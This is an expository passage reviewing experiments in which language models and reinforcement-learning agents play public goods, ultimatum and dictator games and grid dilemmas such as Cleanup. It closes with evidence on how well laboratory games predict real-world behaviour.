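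Bin Tareaf ran a cleaner test by changing only the instruction. When he told Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, its cooperation rate in a repeated two-player dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. This supports the idea that reasoning can reduce cooperation, at least in that model.

Free-riding is also not a mistake if a player only wants tokens for itself. The multiplier was 1.6 in both groups, so $m$ was 0.23 when all seven players joined the same one. A player who contributed 20 tokens then got back less than 5 from its own contribution. Llama-3.3-70B justified a full contribution partly by writing that it would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is false without rewards or punishments, but it could be partly right with them, because a high contributor may earn something back. Still, models can evidently cooperate for bad reasons, as confused people can,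 and better reasoning would then reduce cooperation by removing the error.

### Punishment and reward

In many human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions. In Bin Tareaf's version of the game, it significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 10.6 points. Each player could spend up to 10 points on punishing each of the others, and every point spent removed 3 from the target.

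The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change. This correlation does not show what caused the drops, because it does not account for whom the models punished. If they mostly punished high contributors, contributing less would be a sensible response.

When punishment was available, the Qwen2.5 models Teo tested contributed 0.25 to 2.3 points less in the last round, while the people he compared them with contributed about 12 points more. Among the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more received more punishment, but with the 32-billion-parameter model, low contributors received more.

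This resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in some cities, but revenge is an unlikely explanation. How much a player punished others was almost unrelated to how much it had been punished in the previous round. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models tended to punish high contributors even in the first round, before any player had a reason for revenge. Calling the punishment a "deduction" or a "fee" changed contributions, but not in a consistent direction. Teo advises caution about which players were punished, because this changed with both model size and wording. His program also treated unreadable replies as decisions not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

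In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted for language models, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, but all nine model versions rewarded more often than they punished. Llama-3.3-70B almost never punished, yet it contributed slightly more than the human average of 18.3 tokens.

The rules of the two kinds of experiment explain part of this difference. Bin Tareaf and Teo offered only punishment, and each point spent on it cost the group 4 points in total. A reward in the other game moved a token from one player to another, so a model that tended to respond to its partners could do so without making the group poorer. Rewards for high contributors also reduced the cost of contributing. But the models differed too, and nobody has tested the same models under both sets of rules to separate the two explanations.

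### Cooperative examples

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise contributions by adding "anchor" players, simple programs that always contribute everything. Each group of ten included zero, one or two anchors, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They also varied whether players saw each other's contributions or only the average, and whether players knew when the game would end.

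Without anchors, DeepSeek-V3 players lowered the share of their wealth they contributed by about 3 percentage points per round. One anchor nearly stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slight rise. GPT-4.1's contributions started higher and fell faster, while Gemini's tended to rise. Letting players see individual contributions slowed the decline about as much as adding one anchor.

This decline appears to contradict the flat or rising contributions that Bin Tareaf and Teo found, but the games have different incentives. Players in Hu and colleagues' game kept their earnings from round to round and contributed a share of everything they had. The pot tripled and there were ten players, so $m$ was 0.3. If all of them contributed everything in all ten rounds, each player's initial 10 tokens would grow to 590,490.

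In this game, contributing can be profitable even for a selfish player. A token in the pot gives each of the ten players 0.3 tokens. If the other nine contribute all they have in the next round, the 2.7 tokens they gained bring the first player another 0.81, for a total return of 1.11 tokens. With two rounds still to come, the first player breaks even if the others contribute only about 34% of their wealth each time. A high contribution is often a good investment until near the end. The anchors make it safer by showing that some players will keep investing.

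After the tenth round, Hu and colleagues tested whether the cooperation would carry over to a new setting. The models played one more round with nine "new strangers" and no anchors, keeping only a written summary of their beliefs from the earlier game. Having played with anchors did not significantly change their contributions. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, GPT-4.1 contributed very little, and Gemini remained generous. However, when GPT-4.1 had played with two anchors and visible contributions, it contributed about 2 tokens more than otherwise expected.

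Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. The results are consistent with that, but the test changed several things at once. Contributing in a single round with strangers never raises a player's own payoff, so a player who had contributed only to earn more in later rounds should stop. The experimenters also erased most of the history, the only place where a model with fixed parameters can keep what it has learned. With three groups per condition, they could easily have missed a modest effect, and the one exception, for GPT-4.1, needs to be replicated.

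### Offers and acceptance thresholds

Wang and colleagues also compared models with people in the Ultimatum Game, with 100 dollars to split. As a responder, GPT-4o named 1 dollar as its lowest acceptable offer in all 100 trials, which is the subgame-perfect answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were also willing to accept less than people were on average, while DeepSeek-V3 did not differ significantly from people. As a proposer, Qwen2.5-7B offered more than people did.

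In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse the offer, GPT-4o always chose an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion cannot explain both this choice and GPT-4o's acceptance of 1 dollar out of 100 in the ultimatum game, because it never lets $\beta$, the dislike of being ahead, exceed $\alpha$, the dislike of being behind. The equal split requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.5, while accepting 1 dollar requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.01 or less. GPT-4o's answers suggest that its $\beta$ exceeds its $\alpha$, or that it follows different rules in different tasks.

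Despite this, GPT-4o passed a version of the Turing test in every game. The test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and checks which is more common among people. A model that always gives the most common human answer would pass easily, although people in a real group don't all answer alike. The test therefore measures whether single answers are plausible, but gives little evidence of whether a population of models would resemble a human one.

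In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to be greedy, fair or selfless when dividing 10 dollars. Fair proposers and responders always reached agreement. Greedy pairs also agreed in about 94% of games, so one side usually had to give way. Greedy and selfless models chose strategies that suited their roles but were less extreme than the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may explain this.

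Their game allowed up to five rounds over the same sum, and a responder lost nothing by rejecting an offer before the last round. Its agreement rates are therefore not comparable with those from the single-stage game.

### A test for memorised answers

A model that rejects low offers may be choosing based on the payoffs, or it may be reproducing a pattern from text about human responders. Both would produce the same behaviour in the standard game, so Bin Tareaf changed the rules to give responders 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder that maximises its points should now reject anything below 40, whereas one that reproduces the human pattern would reject only offers below about a third of the sum, so their responses should differ for offers between 30 and 40 points.

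At first, the models made offers to copies of themselves, and many never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each under both sets of rules.

Only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model among the twelve, put its threshold in the right place. It rejected more than 95% of offers between 10 and 37 points and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds in the right direction and two in the wrong direction. Three showed no clear threshold under the new rules. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

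The best evidence for memorisation comes from Qwen3-32B. It had no threshold in the standard game, but under the new rules it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. The change in payoffs seems to have triggered the usual human threshold, although that threshold no longer earned the most points. Other failures are harder to interpret, because a model that accepts everything may not have understood the new rule. Bin Tareaf also asked the models to name the experiment from its instructions, and whether they could did not predict how they played.

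The correct answer is 40 only for a responder that cares only about its own points. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, a responder would reject offers below about 43 if rejection still left the proposer with nothing. A threshold slightly above 40 could therefore reflect a preference about fairness, so the test is best at detecting models that ignore the payoffs.

SILICA is a preprint by a single author. The suggestion that reasoning helps a model detect changed payoffs is based on one small model, R1-Distill, which completed only part of the tests. None of the twelve models is among the most capable available.

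### How much the wording matters

Bin Tareaf tested two kinds of prompt change across three repeated games. Presenting the same information in a different form, such as a table instead of a sentence, significantly altered the models' behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing what the models were told, for example by giving them a selfish character or shortening their memory, did so in 56 of 111.

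Most changes of form therefore had little effect on most models, but the exceptions were large. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, reversing the order of the two listed actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate from 85% to 27%, even though the payoffs and the words stayed the same. Describing a character in a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions in the Public Goods Game by about 4 points out of 20.

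Wang and colleagues also tested the form of the answer, letting models either name any amount or choose from 21 listed options. The list significantly changed the answers in 55% of their comparisons, which covered both games and two others. Giving the models a gender, age, occupation or other personal trait did so in 36%. These traits affected contributions to the public good least and responders' thresholds in the Ultimatum Game most.

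These effects make it hard to compare results between studies. A high contribution may come from the prompt, as when Huynh and colleagues left out the player's goal, or from the model, as when Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than three times as much as o1-mini under the same rules. It may also come from an institution such as the option to reward. If a study reports only an average for one model and one prompt, readers cannot tell which of these produced the high contribution.

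### Changing the model itself

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to play the dictator game as either a generous or a selfish person. On average, it gave away 49% of the sum as the generous person and 22% as the selfish one. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that differed most between the two conditions.

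From these differences, the researchers built a "steering vector", a pattern they added to the model's internal activity while it was answering. Adding the vector increased contributions in the Public Goods Game and offers in the Ultimatum Game, and subtracting it reduced both. The vector had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it did not simply raise every number the model gave.

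The same vector also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. An altruistic responder should accept lower offers, since accepting gives the proposer money. The vector therefore seems to represent something closer to equal division than to generosity, despite the paper's title.

Steering shows that one internal change can affect a model's play in both games. It is not learning, because the researchers choose the vector's direction, the model's parameters stay the same, and the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector.

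None of these studies trained a language model on the rewards of either game, so they leave open whether a model rewarded only for its own points would learn to free-ride, as simple learners do, and whether it would then cooperate less in other tasks. To find out, researchers could train a model on one game and test it on another with different rules and wording. They would need a copy without this training for comparison, and payoffs that make the usual human answer a bad choice, so that the model could not succeed just by remembering published experiments.

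## The same dilemmas in environments with space and time

In the single-stage Public Goods Game, a player contributes 20 points by naming the number. Most real contributions take longer. Farmers who share an irrigation channel, for example, have to go and clear it, which takes time away from their own fields. Researchers model such work with Markov games, usually on a small grid where agents move one square at a time and need many actions to produce a public good. This makes the games more realistic but the results harder to interpret.

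### Cooperation as a policy

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) object to models that treat cooperation as a single action. They argue that people in real dilemmas cooperate to varying degrees over time, see only part of what is going on, and can react to what someone else is starting to do. "Cooperate" and "defect" therefore describe whole policies.

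Their definition of a sequential social dilemma keeps the payoffs of an ordinary two-player dilemma but takes them from policies. Let $R$ be the long-term reward each agent gets when both follow a cooperative policy, and $P$ the reward when both follow a defecting one. If one agent cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

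$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than both mutual defection and being exploited. The third means that two agents cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other. The last gives them a reason to defect, which is greed if $T > R$ and fear if $P > S$.

Nobody can work out these four numbers by hand for a game with thousands of situations, so researchers estimate them in an empirical payoff table. Leibo and colleagues did this for a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents trained where apples were plentiful seldom fired, while those trained where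 apples were scarce and hits removed a rival for longer fired often. The researchers used the peaceful policies as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors. They drew policies from the two groups, had them play each other for 1,000 steps, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of the table, repeating this until the averages stopped changing.

When Gathering was a dilemma, its payoff table was usually a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear as motives to defect. But the table includes only the policies the researchers put into it, so defecting may be the best choice there even if a third policy, which no agent learned, would earn more than either cooperating or defecting.

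The case against single-action models comes from comparing Gathering with a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and a capture earns more reward if both are close by. Some versions of Wolfpack also produce a prisoner's dilemma, so the two games would look alike in a model based only on payoffs. But agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, so the larger network helped with the harder policy in both games. A payoff table cannot predict this result because it leaves out how hard each policy is to learn.

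Patience can make contributing worthwhile in the repeated Public Goods Game, but in both Gathering and Wolfpack, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent that spends time aiming an attack now has the apples to itself later. Whether far-sighted agents cooperate therefore depends on whether cooperation or defection pays off later.

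### More than two players

With five players and two policies, a full payoff table would have 32 cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, use a Schelling diagram instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It has two curves. One shows what an agent earns by cooperating when $x$ of the other players cooperate, $C(x)$, and the other shows what it earns by defecting, $D(x)$. For $n$ players, the game is a sequential social dilemma if

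$$C(n-1) > D(0), \qquad C(n-1) > C(0),$$

and if $D(x)$ is above $C(x)$ when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

In the four-player example with 20 points and $m = 0.4$, the curves are straight lines:

$$C(x) = 8(x+1), \qquad D(x) = 20 + 8x.$$

Defecting always earns 12 more than cooperating, so the two payoff lines never meet. In a Markov game the lines can cross, and then the better choice depends on how many others cooperate.

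### Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues tested a grid game called Cleanup, which has become the usual version of the Public Goods Game extended in space and time. Five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in a field. Waste keeps appearing in a river some distance away, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Once it covers 40% of the river, they stop growing. Each episode starts with the river just past that point, so somebody has to clean before anyone can earn anything. Agents remove waste with a cleaning beam. They also have a fining beam, which deducts 1 from its user's reward and 50 from the target's.

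| Public Goods Game | Cleanup |
|---|---|
| Keeping points | Staying in the field to pick apples |
| Contributing points | Going to the river to remove waste |
| Points lost by contributing | Apples missed while cleaning |
| The multiplied pot | Faster apple growth |
| An equal share for everyone | Whatever apples each agent reaches first |
| Paying to punish | Firing the fining beam |

The two games differ most in how agents share the benefit. A contributor in the abstract game automatically gets $m$ back for every point, while a cleaner benefits only if it returns to the field while there are still apples to pick.

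Cleanup also has a threshold, which the linear game lacks. In the version in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of fast-running grid environments, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. The Schelling diagram for this version shows greed without fear. An agent does better by leaving the river to others if enough of them clean, but it gains nothing by defecting when nobody else cleans. In the version used in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even exploited cleaners earn more than they would if everyone defected. Free-riding is therefore not a dominant strategy in Cleanup, and selfish agents would not necessarily all refuse to clean. If one more cleaner would start the apples growing, a selfish agent may do best to become that cleaner.

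Cleanup has several features that the abstract game lacks. An agent that cleans loses apples now and gains some later, so it has to connect an action with a reward many steps away. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it, so one in the field may not know whether anyone is cleaning and cannot easily act as a conditional cooperator. In the Public Goods Game, the group does best when everyone contributes everything, but in Cleanup a group in which everyone cleans all the time picks no apples. Some agents should clean while others harvest, or they should take turns. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes this as having to learn when and where to cooperate as well as whether to.

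Finally, the agents have to discover that cleaning helps. At the start of an episode, an agent that removes a little waste sees no apples grow. It has to keep cleaning for many steps, walk to the field, pick an apple and connect that apple with the cleaning. An agent that acts at random will rarely do all this. Willis and colleagues found the problem so severe that, while choosing their learning algorithm's settings, they capped the pollution so that any cleaning would make some apples grow.

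Results from different versions of Cleanup are hard to compare because the maps and the number of agents differ. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, Willis and colleagues used seven, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* used ten.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues gave Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to agents whose policies are neural networks. They call the dislike of being ahead guilt and the dislike of being behind envy. The formula needed one change, because rewards in a Markov game arrive at different times. If two agents pick apples on alternate steps, one of them is ahead at every step even though they are doing equally well. The researchers therefore compare running totals in which old apples gradually lose weight:

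$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can see everyone's total, which is much more than it could learn from the game itself.

Selfish agents failed to cooperate in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more than selfish agents did, but envy did not have this effect.

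The strongest results came with a guilt weight $\beta$ of 0.05. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.6 needed in the single-stage game with $m = 0.4$, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps and the agent is penalized for being ahead at each of them. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, for example, an apple that put an agent further ahead of all the others would lead to total penalties of $0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$, equal to the reward for the apple.

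Guilt changes which choice is best in the single-stage game. In Cleanup, it also gives a harvester an immediate signal that something is wrong, long before the river is too dirty for apples to grow. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the guilt penalty, and the benefit of guilt disappeared. A delay should have mattered much less if guilt worked only by changing the long-term payoffs.

The effect of envy differs more between the two settings. In the single-stage game, a free-rider can avoid punishment only by putting more into the pot. An agent fined in Cleanup has many ways to avoid it, and some of them, such as standing still or keeping out of range, do not clean the river. As Hughes and colleagues explain, fines do not directly make cleaning more attractive.

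The opposite happened in their second game, Harvest, a commons dilemma in which agents can use up a shared resource. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that agents strip completely never recovers. A single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing by fining the others, because the group needs agents to back off. Even so, the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained. With each fine, the players together lose reward worth 51 apples, whereas in the laboratory example they together lose 4 points for each point spent on punishment.

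Agents that feel guilt are also easy to exploit, and cooperation lasts only if most of the group feels it. In the single-stage model, too, one free-rider can be enough to end cooperation.

### Failing to cooperate and failing to learn

Selfish agents that never clean the river may have learned to leave the work to others, or they may never have learned what cleaning does. Selfish agents earned nothing in the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, but the ones that Willis and colleagues trained did much better, so selfish agents can evidently earn more than zero. Willis and colleagues first trained a single agent until it could both clean and harvest, then added more players one at a time. At the end of this stage, three of the seven agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and went back only when the apples stopped growing. The two versions have different maps, so this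 preparation may not explain the whole difference in returns.

Guo, Shi and colleagues also varied the weight agents gave to each other's rewards. The first column of the table shows how much another agent's apple counted relative to an agent's own.

| Weight on another agent's apple | Average return in Cleanup | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 340 |
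| 0.75 | 1,310 | 410 |
| 1 | 970 | 90 |

When every apple counts equally, all the agents have the same goal, so selfishness cannot explain the fall from 1,780 to 970. But the agents cannot easily tell whose actions produced the shared reward, and an idle agent gets as much as a busy one. Sharing all rewards has the opposite effect in the linear game, where it helps agents learn that contributing raises their reward. One contribution there changes one payoff immediately, whereas the reward in Cleanup depends on the actions of a whole group over a long episode.

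Willis and colleagues used a similar exchange of rewards to estimate the self-interest level, the largest share of its reward each agent can keep before the dilemma returns. They started with agents that had learned to act selfishly, lowered the share $s$ in steps, and looked for the highest $s$ at which the group's total reward was not significantly worse than the best they had measured. Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding because the agents have to abandon habits that used to earn them rewards.

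They placed the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest, a version of the Harvest game, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. Since the level in the linear game is $m$, Cleanup with seven agents is by this measure about as hard as a seven-player linear game with a multiplier between 1.75 and 2. The difference between the two environments is less certain, partly because there were only five training runs at each setting. The researchers counted a result as worse if its $p$-value was below 0.1, and the result for Cleanup agents that kept 29% had a $p$-value of 0.06. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, both environments would have the same estimate.

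Commons Harvest is a clear case of failure to cooperate. One agent alone learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, and groups of two to four also did so in every run. With five or more agents, the apples ran out. These agents had already learned how to harvest sustainably, but as the group grew, each bore less of the loss from overharvesting. Sharing rewards restored the group's performance.

Externality Mushrooms, the third environment, turned out not to be a dilemma. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1, or green ones, which give 2 divided equally among all five. (There are two other colours.) If we count only the immediate rewards, the choice is exactly a public goods game with $m = 0.4$, because an agent that eats green gives up 1 and all five players get 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gains later when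 the others eat the new green mushrooms, and this is worth more to it than eating red. Agents that trained from scratch ate almost nothing but red, which looked like free-riding but was a mistake that lowered their own rewards. Agents learned to eat green only when they started training in small groups, where each eater's share of a green mushroom is larger.

In *SocialJax*, sharing rewards raised the return in a related mushroom game from 232 to as much as 415. The environments are not identical, so this game may be a real dilemma. But the same mistake could explain the rise if the selfish agents did not have a fair chance to learn what the shared mushrooms are worth.

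*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) studies how randomness affects a grid version of the Stag Hunt. Two agents get 25 each if they catch a stag together. An agent gets 2 for picking a plant and loses 1 if it meets the stag alone. The researchers made eight versions by fixing or randomising where the agents started, where the stag started and how the stag moved. In five versions the agents learned to hunt most of the time. In the other three, which all had a randomly moving stag, the agents only picked plants, so they earned about 4 between them in each episode, out of a possible 50.

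Hunting was still possible in those three versions. Agents that had practised in a game where plants were worth nothing kept hunting fairly often when the plants regained their value. An empirical payoff table built from the hunting and foraging policies was still a Stag Hunt. In one version, two hunters earned about 15 each and two foragers about 2 each.

With these rewards, hunting has a higher expected reward than foraging whenever the partner hunts with a probability above 3/26, or about 12%. By the usual definition, this makes hunting the risk-dominant choice, the safer one for a player who is unsure what the partner will do, as well as the one with the higher joint reward. Yasir and colleagues therefore mislabel foraging when they conclude that complexity drives agents to the risk-dominant equilibrium. They also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their joint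 reward. It did badly in the same three versions, although it did not have to guess what a partner would do. Its results also varied widely in the easier versions, so it is not an ideal comparison. Longer training and other settings did not help the separate agents. Most likely they found the plants first and caught a moving stag together too rarely to learn its value.

### Language models in Cleanup

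A language model can read in the rules of Cleanup that cleaning makes apples grow, rather than having to discover it by accident. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by hiding how to clean. An agent has to pick up two tools in the right order, and only 7 of the 16 ordered pairs do anything. Five copies of a model played five trials of 400 steps on the same map, and each copy wrote itself short notes for the next trial.

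The agents had learned nearly all the tool pairs they would ever know by the end of the second trial. After that, for nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents cleaned. To tell whether this was free-riding or a sensible division of labour, the researchers looked at the total waste removed. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, the total stayed high and so did the rewards. With GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the total fell and the agents earned less. These agents knew how to clean and had done it before, so their failure was one of cooperation. One agent wrote in a note, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

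In another test, one copy each of five models played together. The Claude agent kept cleaning the river while two of the others almost stopped. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most. But a single cleaner can keep the river clean for everyone, and the mixed team picked more apples than any team of copies except Claude's. In the harvesting game, an agent that holds back only leaves more for the rest. The Claude agent stopped holding back once it saw the others strip the trees, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for weaker teams.

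Several models in these environments contributed less with experience, as people do, whereas the smaller and older models in the abstract game mostly kept their contributions flat or raised them. Because the models were different, the environment may not explain this difference in behavior. Each environment also had only three sets of hidden rules, too few to rank the models reliably.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) instead trained a language model on collective rewards and tested it at intervals in an abstract public goods game that was not part of the training. Without punishment, the model's average contribution was 49% of the endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at step 200. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. Training on collective rewards therefore did not make the model steadily willing to contribute, and a test at step 100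 alone would have greatly overstated its cooperation.

### The case for simple games

Leibo and colleagues accept that realism alone does not make a model better. If a grid game and a payoff table lead to the same conclusion, the table is the better model because it is simpler. Grid games are worth using when the difficulty of learning a policy changes the result, as it did in Gathering and Wolfpack.

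The abstract game has an exact solution, so a researcher knows what selfish agents should do before running any experiments. In the linear game, simple algebra gives the self-interest level. In Cleanup, researchers needed a long series of training runs to narrow the level to a range, and that range depends on which statistical test they use. The problem is worse in Externality Mushrooms, whose designers could not tell from the rules whether it was a dilemma.

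Simple games also take little computing time to rerun. Guo, Shi and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coins, one of the simpler grid games, used to take 150 to 1,300 hours with common training software on Melting Pot, the suite of multi-agent environments that now includes Cleanup. Their version takes under three hours on one graphics processor. This makes replication far more practical, but most published results in these environments are still based on only a few runs.

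The causes of a change are also easier to identify in the Public Goods Game. Raising $m$ reduces how much a contributor loses and makes that loss harder for a learner to notice, but researchers can calculate both effects. If apples grow faster in Cleanup, cleaning earns more reward, and agents also find their first apples sooner. Agents might then clean more because the incentive is stronger or because the learning problem is easier, and separating the two takes further experiments. Before calling agents that fail in a grid game selfish, researchers should therefore test them in a setting where incentives cannot be the problem, such as with a shared reward or practice alone.

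### Extended versions of the Ultimatum Game

These suites have no counterpart to the Ultimatum Game that is as well established as Cleanup is for the Public Goods Game. None of the nine environments in *SocialJax* lets one agent propose a division and another refuse it.

Hughes and colleagues built grid versions of the simpler dictator game, in which nobody can refuse an offer. Two agents sit in separate rooms. In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room, and the agent there can press a button that sends every apple it has not yet eaten to the other room. The size of the offer depends on when the agent presses the button, so an agent that eats 60 of 100 apples first has offered 40. Selfish agents did not give apples away, while guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often. In Take apples, the left room has twice as many apples as the right, and the agent on the right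 can press a button that removes whatever the left agent has not eaten. Envious agents used this button, which resembles rejecting an unequal offer, except that the agent on the right keeps its own apples.

A button that removed the remaining apples from both rooms would come closer to the Ultimatum Game, but the left agent could still eat its share before making an offer. If it eats 60 apples and then sends over 40, the right agent loses 40 by refusing and the left agent loses nothing, so the threat of refusal that protects responders in the ordinary game would have no force. The designer would have to keep both agents from eating until the right agent had answered, which would remove much of what space and time added.

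Bargaining over several rounds is much better understood in theory than in grid worlds, since the predicted offer follows from how fast the sum shrinks. Bargaining over several goods changes the problem more, because the total value is no longer fixed. Suppose one agent values a basket of apples at 70 points and a basket of pears at 30, and the other agent values them the other way round. Each gets 50 points if they split both baskets equally, but 70 if each takes its favourite. Agents can therefore lose points by misjudging what the other wants as well as by refusing an unfair share.

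In Gift Refinement, one of the *SocialJax* environments, agents can give tokens to each other. A token becomes more valuable when it changes hands, so everyone gains if the gifts go both ways. Selfish agents had an average return of 105, compared with 505 for agents with a common reward. Any weaker form of reward sharing did markedly worse than a common reward. Because agents give on trust and do not bargain over terms, the game is closer to a social dilemma than to the Ultimatum Game.

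Language models have also negotiated in richer settings. Guo, Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on negotiation among such models and on Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain over alliances and fight for territory. A player can do badly in Diplomacy because of poor tactics or a broken promise, so the final result is weak evidence of how the player divides a gain or which offers it would refuse. To study those choices, researchers would need to record each offer and refusal, and what each player stood to lose.

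## Field studies, and groups of people and machines

Economists have tested whether people's choices in the Public Goods Game and the Ultimatum Game predict what they do elsewhere. Computer scientists have tested whether rules and programs trained on such games also work with real players. So far, a person's choices in a game have not predicted any single thing they do outside it very well. The trained rules and programs have done better, but only in the tasks they were built for.

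### Levitt and List's doubts

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises six reasons that the economists Levitt and List gave in 2007 for why laboratory games might mislead. People in a laboratory know that an experimenter is watching, and their choices are unlikely to stay anonymous. The context affects what they do, and the experimenter cannot fully control it. The stakes and the participants differ from those in real life. Experiments also limit what people can do and for how long. In the dictator game, for example, people become less generous when the rules let them take money from the other player as well as give it.

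These problems affect different conclusions. If being watched makes everyone contribute 5 points more, the laboratory average is too high, but the most generous people in the laboratory are still the most generous outside it. If one person cares about forests and another about schools, the laboratory average may be about right, but a game that involves neither cause will not predict who gives to which. Even if both the average and the ranking are wrong, a change in the rules, such as a higher marginal return, may still raise contributions both in the laboratory and outside it.

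Defenders of the games rely on this last possibility. When an experimenter randomly assigns people to groups that can punish free-riders and groups that can't, any reliable difference in contributions comes from the option to punish. That difference is evidence of what punishment can do, even if the people who punish most in the laboratory never confront a neighbour. Falk and Heckman add that most of the doubts can be studied in a laboratory, for instance by varying the stakes or how closely the experimenter watches.

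Camerer went further in his reply to Levitt and List, writing that most experimental economists do not consider realism or generalisability especially important. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez disagree, because few of their colleagues would be happy to study only how people play games. The argument about mechanisms is the better defence, but it does not support the common practice of treating someone's contribution as a measure of how cooperative they are in general.

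### The same people in the laboratory and outside

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested that practice with 363 people from a London subject pool, mostly current and former students. On one day, participants played seven short games for money. The public goods game had four players with £10 each and a marginal return of 0.5, and in the ultimatum games players divided £10. On another day, each participant left the laboratory with £30 in notes and coins and met a research assistant who asked for help carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Each participant faced only one of these requests and had no reason to connect it with the games.

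The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with six measures of behaviour outside them, one for each of the five requests and one that combined the three kinds of donation. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. It linked the amount people sent in a trust game to their donations to the children's charity. Contributions to the public good did not predict donations to the environmental charity, the request most like a public good.

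Decisions in the games were also only weakly related to how often people said they had helped others in the past. Three of the eight decisions, including contributions to the public good, were significantly correlated with these reports, but no correlation was above 0.2. Most of the decisions were significantly correlated with each other, however, so people were not choosing at random.

This study is good evidence against a strong link, but it could easily have missed a weak one. Between 44 and 73 people faced each request. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.4 would reach significance about five times in six, but a true correlation of 0.14 would reach it about one time in six. Detecting the weaker correlation reliably would take about 400 people per request. The game measures may also contain a lot of error. About one participant in seven rejected an even split of £5 each in the ultimatum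 game, which inequity aversion cannot explain.

The published version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) includes a review of earlier research, in which the average correlation between behaviour in games and in the field was 0.14. A correlation of that size means that a game explains about 2% of the differences between people in field behaviour. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the correlations in that review were statistically significant. The average of 0.14 may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write up a correlation than its absence.

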